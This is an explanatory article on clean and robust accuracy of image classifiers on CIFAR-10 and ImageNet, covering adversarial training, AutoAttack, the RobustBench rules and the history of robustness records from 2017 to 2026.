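# Robust accuracy and clean accuracy on image benchmarks, 2017 to 2026

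## What clean and robust accuracy measure

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images, held back for testing, that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image, within a stated limit, in whatever way does the most harm. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs, the best model trained without any defence reaches a clean accuracy of 99.50%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The best defended model reaches a robust accuracy of about 75%.

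The two numbers come from different models, so the gap between them has two parts. The defended model labels 93.60% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the other model, and loses another 18 points under attack. Ordinary models have far lower robust accuracy. The one that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists for comparison has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

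### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The training set has 50,000 pictures and the test set has 10,000, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 pictures. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers.

ImageNet is larger in every respect. The benchmark version has 1,000 classes, many of them similar (over a hundred are dog breeds), about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, on which researchers report their results. They commonly crop the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 color values. The best clean accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is 91.00%. Strong attacks take time to run on images of this size, so researchers often test on a sample. The RobustBench documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues gives an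 example test that uses 5,000 ImageNet images. With that many images, chance alone can move a score near 60% by about 0.7 points either way, so small differences between ImageNet models mean little.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a model misclassify it. Let F(x) be the class the model assigns to image x, y the correct label, and δ the alteration, a list of numbers the attacker adds to the pixel values. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if F(x + δ) differs from y and δ belongs to a set of allowed alterations.

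That set is half of the threat model, which states what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, assumes a white-box attacker, who has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel value affects the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. The white-box assumption is harsher, and it prevents a defence from scoring well only because the model's details are secret.

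The usual limit on the alteration uses the l-infinity norm, which is simply the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under this rule, the attacker may independently raise or lower every value in the picture by up to ε. Colour values in an image file run from 0 to 255, but software usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so researchers usually write budgets as fractions of 255. At 8/255, the budget for CIFAR-10, a value of 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction.

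The budget has to be small enough that an image's correct label does not change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives an obvious upper limit: an attacker with a budget above half the pixel range can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly. A budget of 8/255 is about a sixteenth of that limit. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and later work kept the figure, which makes results comparable across years. Croce and colleagues also adopted the budgets already established in the literature, on the understanding that no allowed change should alter the true label. This may not always hold on CIFAR-10, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the further concern that changes of this size are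 unrealistically strong and easy to detect.

The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255. The smaller budget does not necessarily make the test easier, because an ImageNet image of the usual size has 49 times as many values to alter as a CIFAR image, and many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the network's output. In the RobustBench documentation, a standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.52% clean accuracy to 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255.

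A robust accuracy score is only meaningful alongside its threat model. RobustBench also ranks CIFAR-10 models against alterations whose l2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) is at most 0.5, and scores in that ranking are higher. Another ranking covers common corruptions such as fog, where no attacker picks the worst case and the score is an average over corruption types and severities.

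### The two scores as formulas

For a test set of n images, with the symbol **1** standing for 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false, the definitions are:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{F(x_i) = y_i\}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{F(x_i+\delta) = y_i\}$$

Robust accuracy differs from clean accuracy only in taking a minimum over the allowed perturbations δ, so an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly for every allowed δ. Because δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, is allowed, an image that the model already gets wrong can never count as robust. A model's robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed its clean accuracy under any budget. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues,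 2019) expresses robust error as the sum of clean error and "boundary error", the share of images that the model labels correctly but that lie within the budget of a point where its answer changes.

A toy case with ten images and two different attacks makes the counting concrete.

| Images | Unaltered | Under attack A | Under attack B | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | right | yes |
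| 7 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | not needed | no |

The model labels nine of the ten unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. It labels seven correctly under attack A, so a tester who ran only that attack would report 70%. Attack B alone would also give 70%, but with a different set of seven images. The model labels only six images correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 60%. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the clean error is 10%, the boundary error is at least 30%, and the robust error is at least 40%.

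Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an untried attack might break an image that survived the others. No practical procedure can try every δ, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. In an example from their documentation, a defended model correctly labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images (92%) before any attack. A simple attack reduces that to 29 (58%). A better attack breaks 19 of the 46, leaving 27 (54%), and a second variant breaks one more, leaving 26 (52%). The same model scores 59.53% on the full test set against the complete set of attacks, so those 50 images happened to be harder than average.

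Certified accuracy gives a lower bound on robust accuracy by counting only the share of test images for which a proof shows that the network stays correct under every allowed alteration. It is usually well below the score under attack. But one small network on the leaderboard, trained with proofs in mind, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and a score under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

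### Training a model against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability: a network that gives the right class 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. Mądry and colleagues proposed to reduce the worst loss that an attacker can cause instead:

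$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and E for the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the alteration that raises the loss most for fixed weights, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If that average could be brought close to zero, no allowed alteration would fool the model on typical images.

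For the inner problem Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves an alteration in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The search starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, PGD computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It then moves all the values at once, each by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π brings any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest limit. For example, a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 can range from 92 to 108. If the random start is 103, the step size is 2 and the gradient points upward for three steps, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

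In adversarial training, the program runs PGD against the current network for each batch of training images, then updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels. It has to make new alterations each time because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update by showing that, under certain conditions, the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not strictly meet those conditions, and PGD finds the worst alteration only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the repeated attacks typically make training more than ten times slower.

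On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a model with seven PGD steps per image and got a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network trained normally. Under attack, its accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, from 56.1% against a single large step to 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This has held up rather well for their own model, which has an accuracy of 44.04% under the stronger test on RobustBench, but it did not hold for every later defence.

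Mądry and colleagues' objective has no separate term for unaltered images and so no dial for setting how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues added one. Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x),\,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\right]$$

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is ordinary training on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's prediction for that image with its prediction for the attacked version x′, and grows as the two drift apart. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) this comparison takes the form of a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term uses no label at all. It asks only for consistency, and so a trainer can apply it to pictures that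 nobody has labelled.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10, using a small network (ResNet-18) and a perturbation budget of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), and tested with twenty-step PGD.

| Weight on consistency (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
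| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15, while raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only one. Changing the weight trades one kind of accuracy for the other without improving the tradeoff itself. With a larger network and a weight of 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy under the same kind of attack.

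### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

That last model shows why the field needed a common test. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 53.08%, more than three points lower than under twenty-step PGD with the same budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced such overestimates to two weaknesses in PGD as people commonly ran it. Its fixed step size doesn't suit every model. And when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow even though adversarial examples exist.

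Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, built from ratios of differences between class scores, so that a model's overconfidence cannot flatten it. It steers the image towards particular wrong classes.
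- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, where the two APGD attacks look for the most harmful change within the budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box method. It tries random changes and watches the output scores, with no use of gradients.

The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four, which is the same worst-case counting as in the toy example. Using different attacks helps because some models resist one but not another. For one defence in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD-CE left an accuracy of 89.48%, but targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. For another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut the accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

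Even four attacks can all fail if a defence merely hides its gradients, so Croce and colleagues restrict which models may enter RobustBench. They exclude models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, for example because the model rounds its inputs to a few coarse levels. They also exclude models with a random element, whose answer to the same picture can vary between runs, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before answering, since an attacker can hardly compute gradients through that process. In their view, such defences often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. The rules also exclude some methods that use randomness and come with proofs of robustness. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such models appears.

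Within these limits, the leaderboard accepts models trained on extra data, which it marks with a note, and combinations of several networks. Each new entry needs a public paper that describes the method, and its makers must share the trained model with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. If Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, the software raises a warning, because an attack that uses less information about the model should not succeed where white-box attacks have failed. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after a model that AutoAttack had scored at 18.50% fell to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack thirty times instead of once.

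Outside researchers can also submit results from attacks designed for a particular model, and the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. The 75% at the start of this section is the AutoAttack score of MeanSparse, which is 75.28%. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, so it ranks second on the CIFAR-10 list, behind a model with 73.71%.

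## The record of robust accuracy and what produced each rise

The top model on the CIFAR-10 list has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, almost 30 points above the 44.04% of the oldest model there, by Mądry and colleagues. About a dozen models have held the record. After Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, the main record holders were Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), Carmon and colleagues (2019), Gowal and colleagues (2020), Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), Peng and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). The table gives their scores from RobustBench. WideResNet is a common type of image network, and a WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers that are ten times as wide as in the basic design.

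| Year | Model | Network | Images added to the original 50,000 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Hendrycks and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet pictures, in an earlier training stage | 54.92% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
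| Oct 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 65.87% |
| Mar 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 66.56% |
| Feb 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.71% |
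| June 2024 | MeanSparse | the 2024 model above, edited | as above | 75.28%, later 73.10% |

The table leaves out two models from 2020 (60.04% and 60.65%) that others soon overtook. It also leaves out a 2021 model that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20% when testers added alterations computed on a related model.

AutoAttack dates from 2020, so the scores for earlier models were measured later, and researchers at the time often saw higher ones. Croce and colleagues document an example from 2020, a model that scores 53.42% under AutoAttack but whose makers reported a robust accuracy of 58%.

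### Where the curve flattens

Taking the best score at the end of each year gives the following gains.

| Year | Best CIFAR-10 score at year's end | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 0 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 0 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 2.6 |

From 2018 to 2020 the record rose by an average of 7.3 points a year. It rose by about a third of a point a year in the next two years, and by 3.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. Progress had therefore nearly stopped once and resumed before the present lull.

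A shortage of new ingredients explains the first flat stretch better than a limit near 66% on CIFAR-10, because other benchmarks stalled at about the same time and at much lower scores. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the best RobustBench entry stayed at 36.88% from October 2020 until early 2023, when Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 42.66%. The ImageNet record stayed at 38.14% from 2020 until September 2022.

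The second flat stretch began after 2024, but the RobustBench leaderboard is not a reliable record of it. In July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first. The leaderboard may simply have been updated less often. In August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last change to the benchmark's code as 31 March 2025.

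The list is missing at least one higher score. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. They trained a vision transformer with synthetic images. This type of network cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. They report a CIFAR-10 gain of 3.9 points over Peng and colleagues' 71.07%, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is only 1.3 points.

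Wu and colleagues' score comes from their own tests, not from RobustBench's organisers. If it holds up, it is the best on CIFAR-10 after the correction to MeanSparse. The leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026, so it can't show whether people or AI systems that run their own experiments have set a record since.

### Better training on the original images

TRADES raised the record from 44.04% to 53.08% on the same type of network, but its new loss may explain only part of the increase. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter matched the gains of almost every newer method by running Mądry and colleagues' procedure and stopping it at the right time.

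Overfitting is far more damaging in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The network's accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, but its accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the trainer first lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and then falls for the rest of the run. The network is increasingly memorising the training images and their altered versions, which helps little with new images.

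Early stopping means keeping the version of the network from the point in training when its robust accuracy peaked. As Wu and colleagues describe it, Wang, Pang and colleagues' recipe sets aside 1,024 training images and attacks them with forty-step PGD after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The version that did best on the attacked images is kept.

Rice and colleagues' model, which scores 53.42% in the example above, is just ahead of TRADES but uses a wider network. It never held the overall record, because Carmon and colleagues had already reached 59.53% with extra photographs. But it showed how easily the effect of a flaw in the training procedure could be mistaken for the benefit of a new loss function.

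Another method from 2020, adversarial weight perturbation, reduces the overfitting directly. Before each update, it shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, much as PGD shifts the pixels. This favours weights that still work well after a small change, and these tend to do better on new images. The method reached 56.17% on WideResNet-34-10 with only the original images, three points more than TRADES.

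After that, progress on the original images almost stopped. A 2024 copy of the leaderboard, which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used as a test question for language models, shows which entries used outside images. Among entries that used neither outside nor synthetic images, the best score rose from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in 2024. Researchers tried new losses, attack schedules and ways of varying the training images in those years, but together these methods added less than a percentage point.

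### More photographs

Adversarial training must make a network classify correctly throughout a small region around each training image. This is harder to learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images than classifying the images alone, so more images could help. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika first trained a network adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size, then continued training it on CIFAR-10, and reached 54.92% robust accuracy.

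Carmon and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found a cheaper source. CIFAR-10's pictures came from a much larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, most of which nobody had checked or sorted by hand. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Pick out about 500,000 pictures from the large collection that look like CIFAR-10 pictures.
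3. Use the ordinary model to guess a label for each.
4. Train a new network on both sets with a TRADES-style loss.

Some of the guessed labels are wrong, but mislabelled images still help because the consistency term does not use labels. Robust accuracy reached 59.53%, more than six points above TRADES, with a network that had fewer layers.

Gowal and colleagues' *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* measures more closely how much the extra photographs contribute. WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on the original images alone and 65.87% when trained with extra photographs, a difference of 8.7 points.

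They also improved the training recipe, which raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points to 62.76% with extra photographs and the same network Carmon and colleagues used, WideResNet-28-10. Switching to the larger WideResNet-70-16 added another 3.1 points.

One of their improvements was weight averaging. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current weights θ:

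$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged copy becomes the finished model. With τ at 0.995, the value in Wang, Pang and colleagues' later recipe, the average mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. The weights fluctuate from one batch of attacked images to the next, and averaging smooths out much of this. The technique came from ordinary training and adds almost no computation.

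A larger network improves robust accuracy mainly when there are enough images to train it. LAS-AT, a 2022 method that used only the original images, gained 1.35 points by going from WideResNet-34-10 to WideResNet-70-16. Gowal and colleagues gained more than twice as much from a similar increase in size with extra photographs.

### Synthetic images

In 2021 researchers began to replace the photographs with synthetic images made by diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Given pure noise, such a model removes a little at a time until a new picture appears. Rebuffi and colleagues added a million of these images in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, and Gowal and colleagues added 100 million in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021).

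Rebuffi and colleagues also used CutMix, a method from ordinary training that pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. They found it worked well with weight averaging, since varied pictures delay overfitting and so training produces good weights to average for longer. Combining the two methods with extra photographs produced the 2021 record of 66.56% robust accuracy.

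The same type of network reached 64.20% when a million synthetic images replaced the photographs, and 66.10% with Gowal and colleagues' 100 million. In 2021, synthetic images therefore brought robust accuracy within about half a point of the record without any outside photographs. The diffusion models had learned only from CIFAR-10's own training set, so RobustBench doesn't mark networks trained on their images as using extra data.

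A generator trained on 50,000 pictures can supply something that those pictures lack, although it adds no new facts about cats or ships. It produces plausible pictures that differ from the originals, so the classifier can't succeed by memorising a fixed set. The generator has also learned something about how natural pictures vary, and the classifier picks up some of this from the generated pictures.

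The next rise came from a better image generator. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues used EDM, a 2022 diffusion model that makes more realistic pictures than its predecessors. With 50 million images, half as many as Gowal and colleagues used in 2021, they reached 70.69% on WideResNet-70-16, 4.6 points above the earlier result. Comparing only entries that use WideResNet-28-10 shows the effect of the images more clearly, since the network size stays the same.

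| Year | Model | Added images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | photographs | 62.76% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million synthetic | 60.73% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million synthetic | 63.38% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 20 million synthetic | 67.31% |

The number of images falls by four fifths between the last two rows, but the score rises by 3.9 points. Better images were probably the main reason for the rise, although the 2023 recipe also used long training (2,400 epochs, according to Wu and colleagues) and differed in other settings. A test by Wu and colleagues also suggests that the images mattered. Their transformer scored 56.85% under forty-step PGD when trained only on the original images, and 73.56% when trained only on synthetic ones.

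Wu and colleagues describe diffusion models as the turning point after a period of stagnation, when researchers worked on losses and network designs and neglected data. Progress did stall for models trained only on the original images, which supports part of this account. But adding more photographs to the training data, with help from larger networks and better training recipes, had already raised the record by more than 12 points between TRADES and October 2020. The lasting advantage of diffusion models was that trainers could generate as many new images as their computing budget allowed.

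### Network design and MeanSparse

Changes to network design have done little for the CIFAR-10 record. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues compared many versions of residual networks under adversarial training and derived rules for balancing depth and width and for choosing the first layers and activation functions. Their modified WideResNet-70-16 scored 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the standard version trained with the same number of synthetic images. The difference is 38 of the 10,000 test images, and chance alone can move a score at this level by about 45. Bartoldson and colleagues then gained 2.6 points with a deeper WideResNet and six times as many synthetic images.

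MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues published in June 2024, involves no new training. It edits a finished network by adding an operation next to its activation functions. For each internal feature z, the method uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that feature over the training images. If z is close to its mean, the operation replaces it with the mean:

$$z \mapsto \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |z-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

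The parameter α sets the band's width. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to correct answers, while an attacker can push many of them at once and shift the output. Removing them should therefore weaken the attack more than it reduces the classifier's accuracy. This seemed to work under AutoAttack.

The same operation also interferes with the attack, because its output inside the band is always μ and its gradient there is zero. Testers got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real network forwards but replaces the flat operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This gave the attack a useful gradient again, and the gains disappeared on every benchmark.

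| Edited model | Score before the edit | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues' network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In all four cases the edited network now scores slightly below the original. The differences could be noise, but the claimed improvement is gone. In July 2026, Bunzel still cited the uncorrected CIFAR-10 score of 75.28% and called MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

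### The ImageNet record

Robust accuracy on ImageNet started lower and rose faster. These are the successive best scores at a perturbation budget of 4/255, most of them from Croce and colleagues' documentation.

| Date | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | ResNet-50 | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% |
| Sept 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 47.60% |
| Feb 2023 | Swin-L | 59.56% |
| Dec 2023 | Swin-L, with an added first stage of training | 59.68% |
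| 2024 | AdvXL (not on the leaderboard) | 71.0% |

MeanSparse's 62.12% would have placed it between the last two rows, but the score did not hold up under the stronger attack. The record rose 8.9 points in 2020, nothing in 2021, 9.5 in 2022, 12.1 in 2023 and, with AdvXL, 11.3 in 2024. The average gain over the five years was 8.4 points a year, with no sign of slowing by the end of 2024.

The first of these models came from a software library by Engstrom and colleagues (2019), and the second from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman and colleagues, 2020). Salman and colleagues were testing whether robust networks make better starting points for other image tasks, so their record was something of a by-product. Part of their gain came from training alone, since their ResNet-50 scored 34.96%, almost six points above Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50.

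*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti and colleagues) set the 2022 record with XCiT-L12, which beat the 2020 record by 9.5 points. People who train ordinary vision transformers usually distort the training images heavily to prevent overfitting. Debenedetti and colleagues got better robust accuracy by using milder distortions and gradually increasing the perturbation budget at the start of training.

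Two comparisons on the leaderboard suggest that transformers don't explain the whole rise. Liu and colleagues (2023), who set the 59.56% record with the transformer Swin-L, also trained ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, which reached 58.48%. The transformer Swin-B scored 38.30% in a 2022 paper and 56.16% in Liu and colleagues' version. Both versions use the same type of network, so the difference of nearly 18 points must come from how they were trained.

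The better recipes include pre-training. For several of the 2023 ConvNeXt models, adversarial training started from a network that ordinary training had already made accurate. This reserves the attacks, which take a lot of computation, for a network that already recognises objects. The December 2023 entry, MIMIR, adds a different first stage, in which the network learns to reconstruct clean pictures from attacked ones with parts hidden. It beats plain Swin-L by 0.12 points, or six pictures in a test of 5,000.

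Scaling up the model and training data raised the ImageNet record for robust accuracy to 71.0%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024; not the Wang of the 2023 CIFAR-10 record) introduced AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on web-scale data, and set the record with a model of about a billion parameters and a dataset of about a billion images. The best ImageNet entry on the RobustBench leaderboard is still 59.68%, more than 11 points below the record.

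### Borrowed ingredients and robustness research

Many of the improvements behind these records came from general AI progress, and others came from people working specifically on attacks and defences. Comparing CIFAR-10 entries that share a network or a set of images gives a rough idea of how much each contributed.

| Ingredient | Mainly from | Comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better adversarial training methods | robustness research | WideResNet-34-10, original images, 2017 to 2022: 44.04% to 58.04% | +14.0 |
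| Extra photographs | general AI | WideResNet-70-16, 2020: 57.14% to 65.87% | +8.7 |
| Synthetic images instead of photographs | general AI | WideResNet-70-16, 2020 to 2021: 57.14% to 66.10% | +9.0 |
| A better diffusion model | general AI | WideResNet-70-16, 2021 to 2023: 66.10% to 70.69% | +4.6 |
| A larger network | general AI | WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16, 100 million synthetic images: 63.38% to 66.10% | +2.7 |
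| Redesigned network | robustness research | WideResNet-70-16, 2023: 70.69% to 71.07% | +0.4 |
| MeanSparse | robustness research | WideResNet-94-16, 2024: 73.71% to 73.10% | −0.6 |

These changes can't be added together, because photographs and synthetic images have much the same effect, larger networks need more images, and papers from different years differ in settings that aren't shown in the table. The labels in the second column are also oversimplified. Some of the 14 points in the first row come from weight averaging and image augmentation, which began in ordinary training. Early stopping is also an old technique, but Rice and colleagues discovered its importance for robustness. Conversely, Carmon and colleagues took the idea of guessed labels from general machine learning but had to work out how to use it against an attacker.

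Up to 2020, research on defences produced large gains without new images. Between October 2020 and 2024, it added less than a point for models trained only on the original images, while the overall record rose by 7.8 points. Nearly all of that later rise depended on more or better synthetic images and larger networks. Wang also attributes recent CIFAR-10 records to added data and recent ImageNet gains to larger models.

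None of these borrowed techniques made a model robust without adversarial training. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has zero robust accuracy, while the same type of network reaches 67.31% with synthetic images and a TRADES-style loss. Diffusion models and larger networks made adversarial training work better, and defence researchers adopted them quickly. Wu and colleagues date the first widely used diffusion method to 2020 and EDM to 2022. The first was supplying training images for robust classifiers by March 2021, and EDM was doing so by February 2023.

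## Clean accuracy over the same years and how the two curves compare

Larger networks and more training images raised clean accuracy before defence researchers adopted them, and by 2020 they had left little room for improvement on CIFAR-10. Bunzel lists the best ordinary models for each year, using leaderboards from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results. In that list, the CIFAR-10 record rises from 99.37% in 2019 to 99.50% in 2020, the last increase shown. The ImageNet record rises from 87.54% in 2019 to 90.20% in 2020 and 91.00% in 2022. The clean record on CIFAR-10 hardly changed while the robust record rose from 66% to 74%.

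### Records missing from the list

The list has gaps. Bunzel notes that Hugging Face trimmed the leaderboards, leaving only 20 to 22 ordinary models for each CIFAR dataset, so a single missing entry can change a record.

Bunzel's CIFAR-10 figure for 2018, 93.57%, is certainly too low. Mądry and colleagues' undefended network reached 95.2% in 2017, and Bunzel's table of network types lists WideResNet-28-10, a 2016 design, at 96.0%. The 2018 record was higher still. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) cite a 1% error, or 99% accuracy, for GPipe, a Google system from November 2018. The jump of almost six points between 2018 and 2019 in Bunzel's list is therefore an artefact of the low 2018 figure, and the true gain was closer to 0.4 points.

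The 2020 figure is also slightly low. Foret and colleagues' training method, SAM, works much like adversarial weight perturbation, but without any attack on the images. With SAM, a large network called EfficientNet-L2 reached 99.70% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. The second score exactly matches Bunzel's CIFAR-100 record, so the leaderboards seem to include the model's CIFAR-100 score but omit its CIFAR-10 score. Later models did not obviously improve on the CIFAR-10 result. The three vision transformers with CIFAR-10 scores in *Vision Transformers in 2022* (2022) range from 99.20% to 99.40%.

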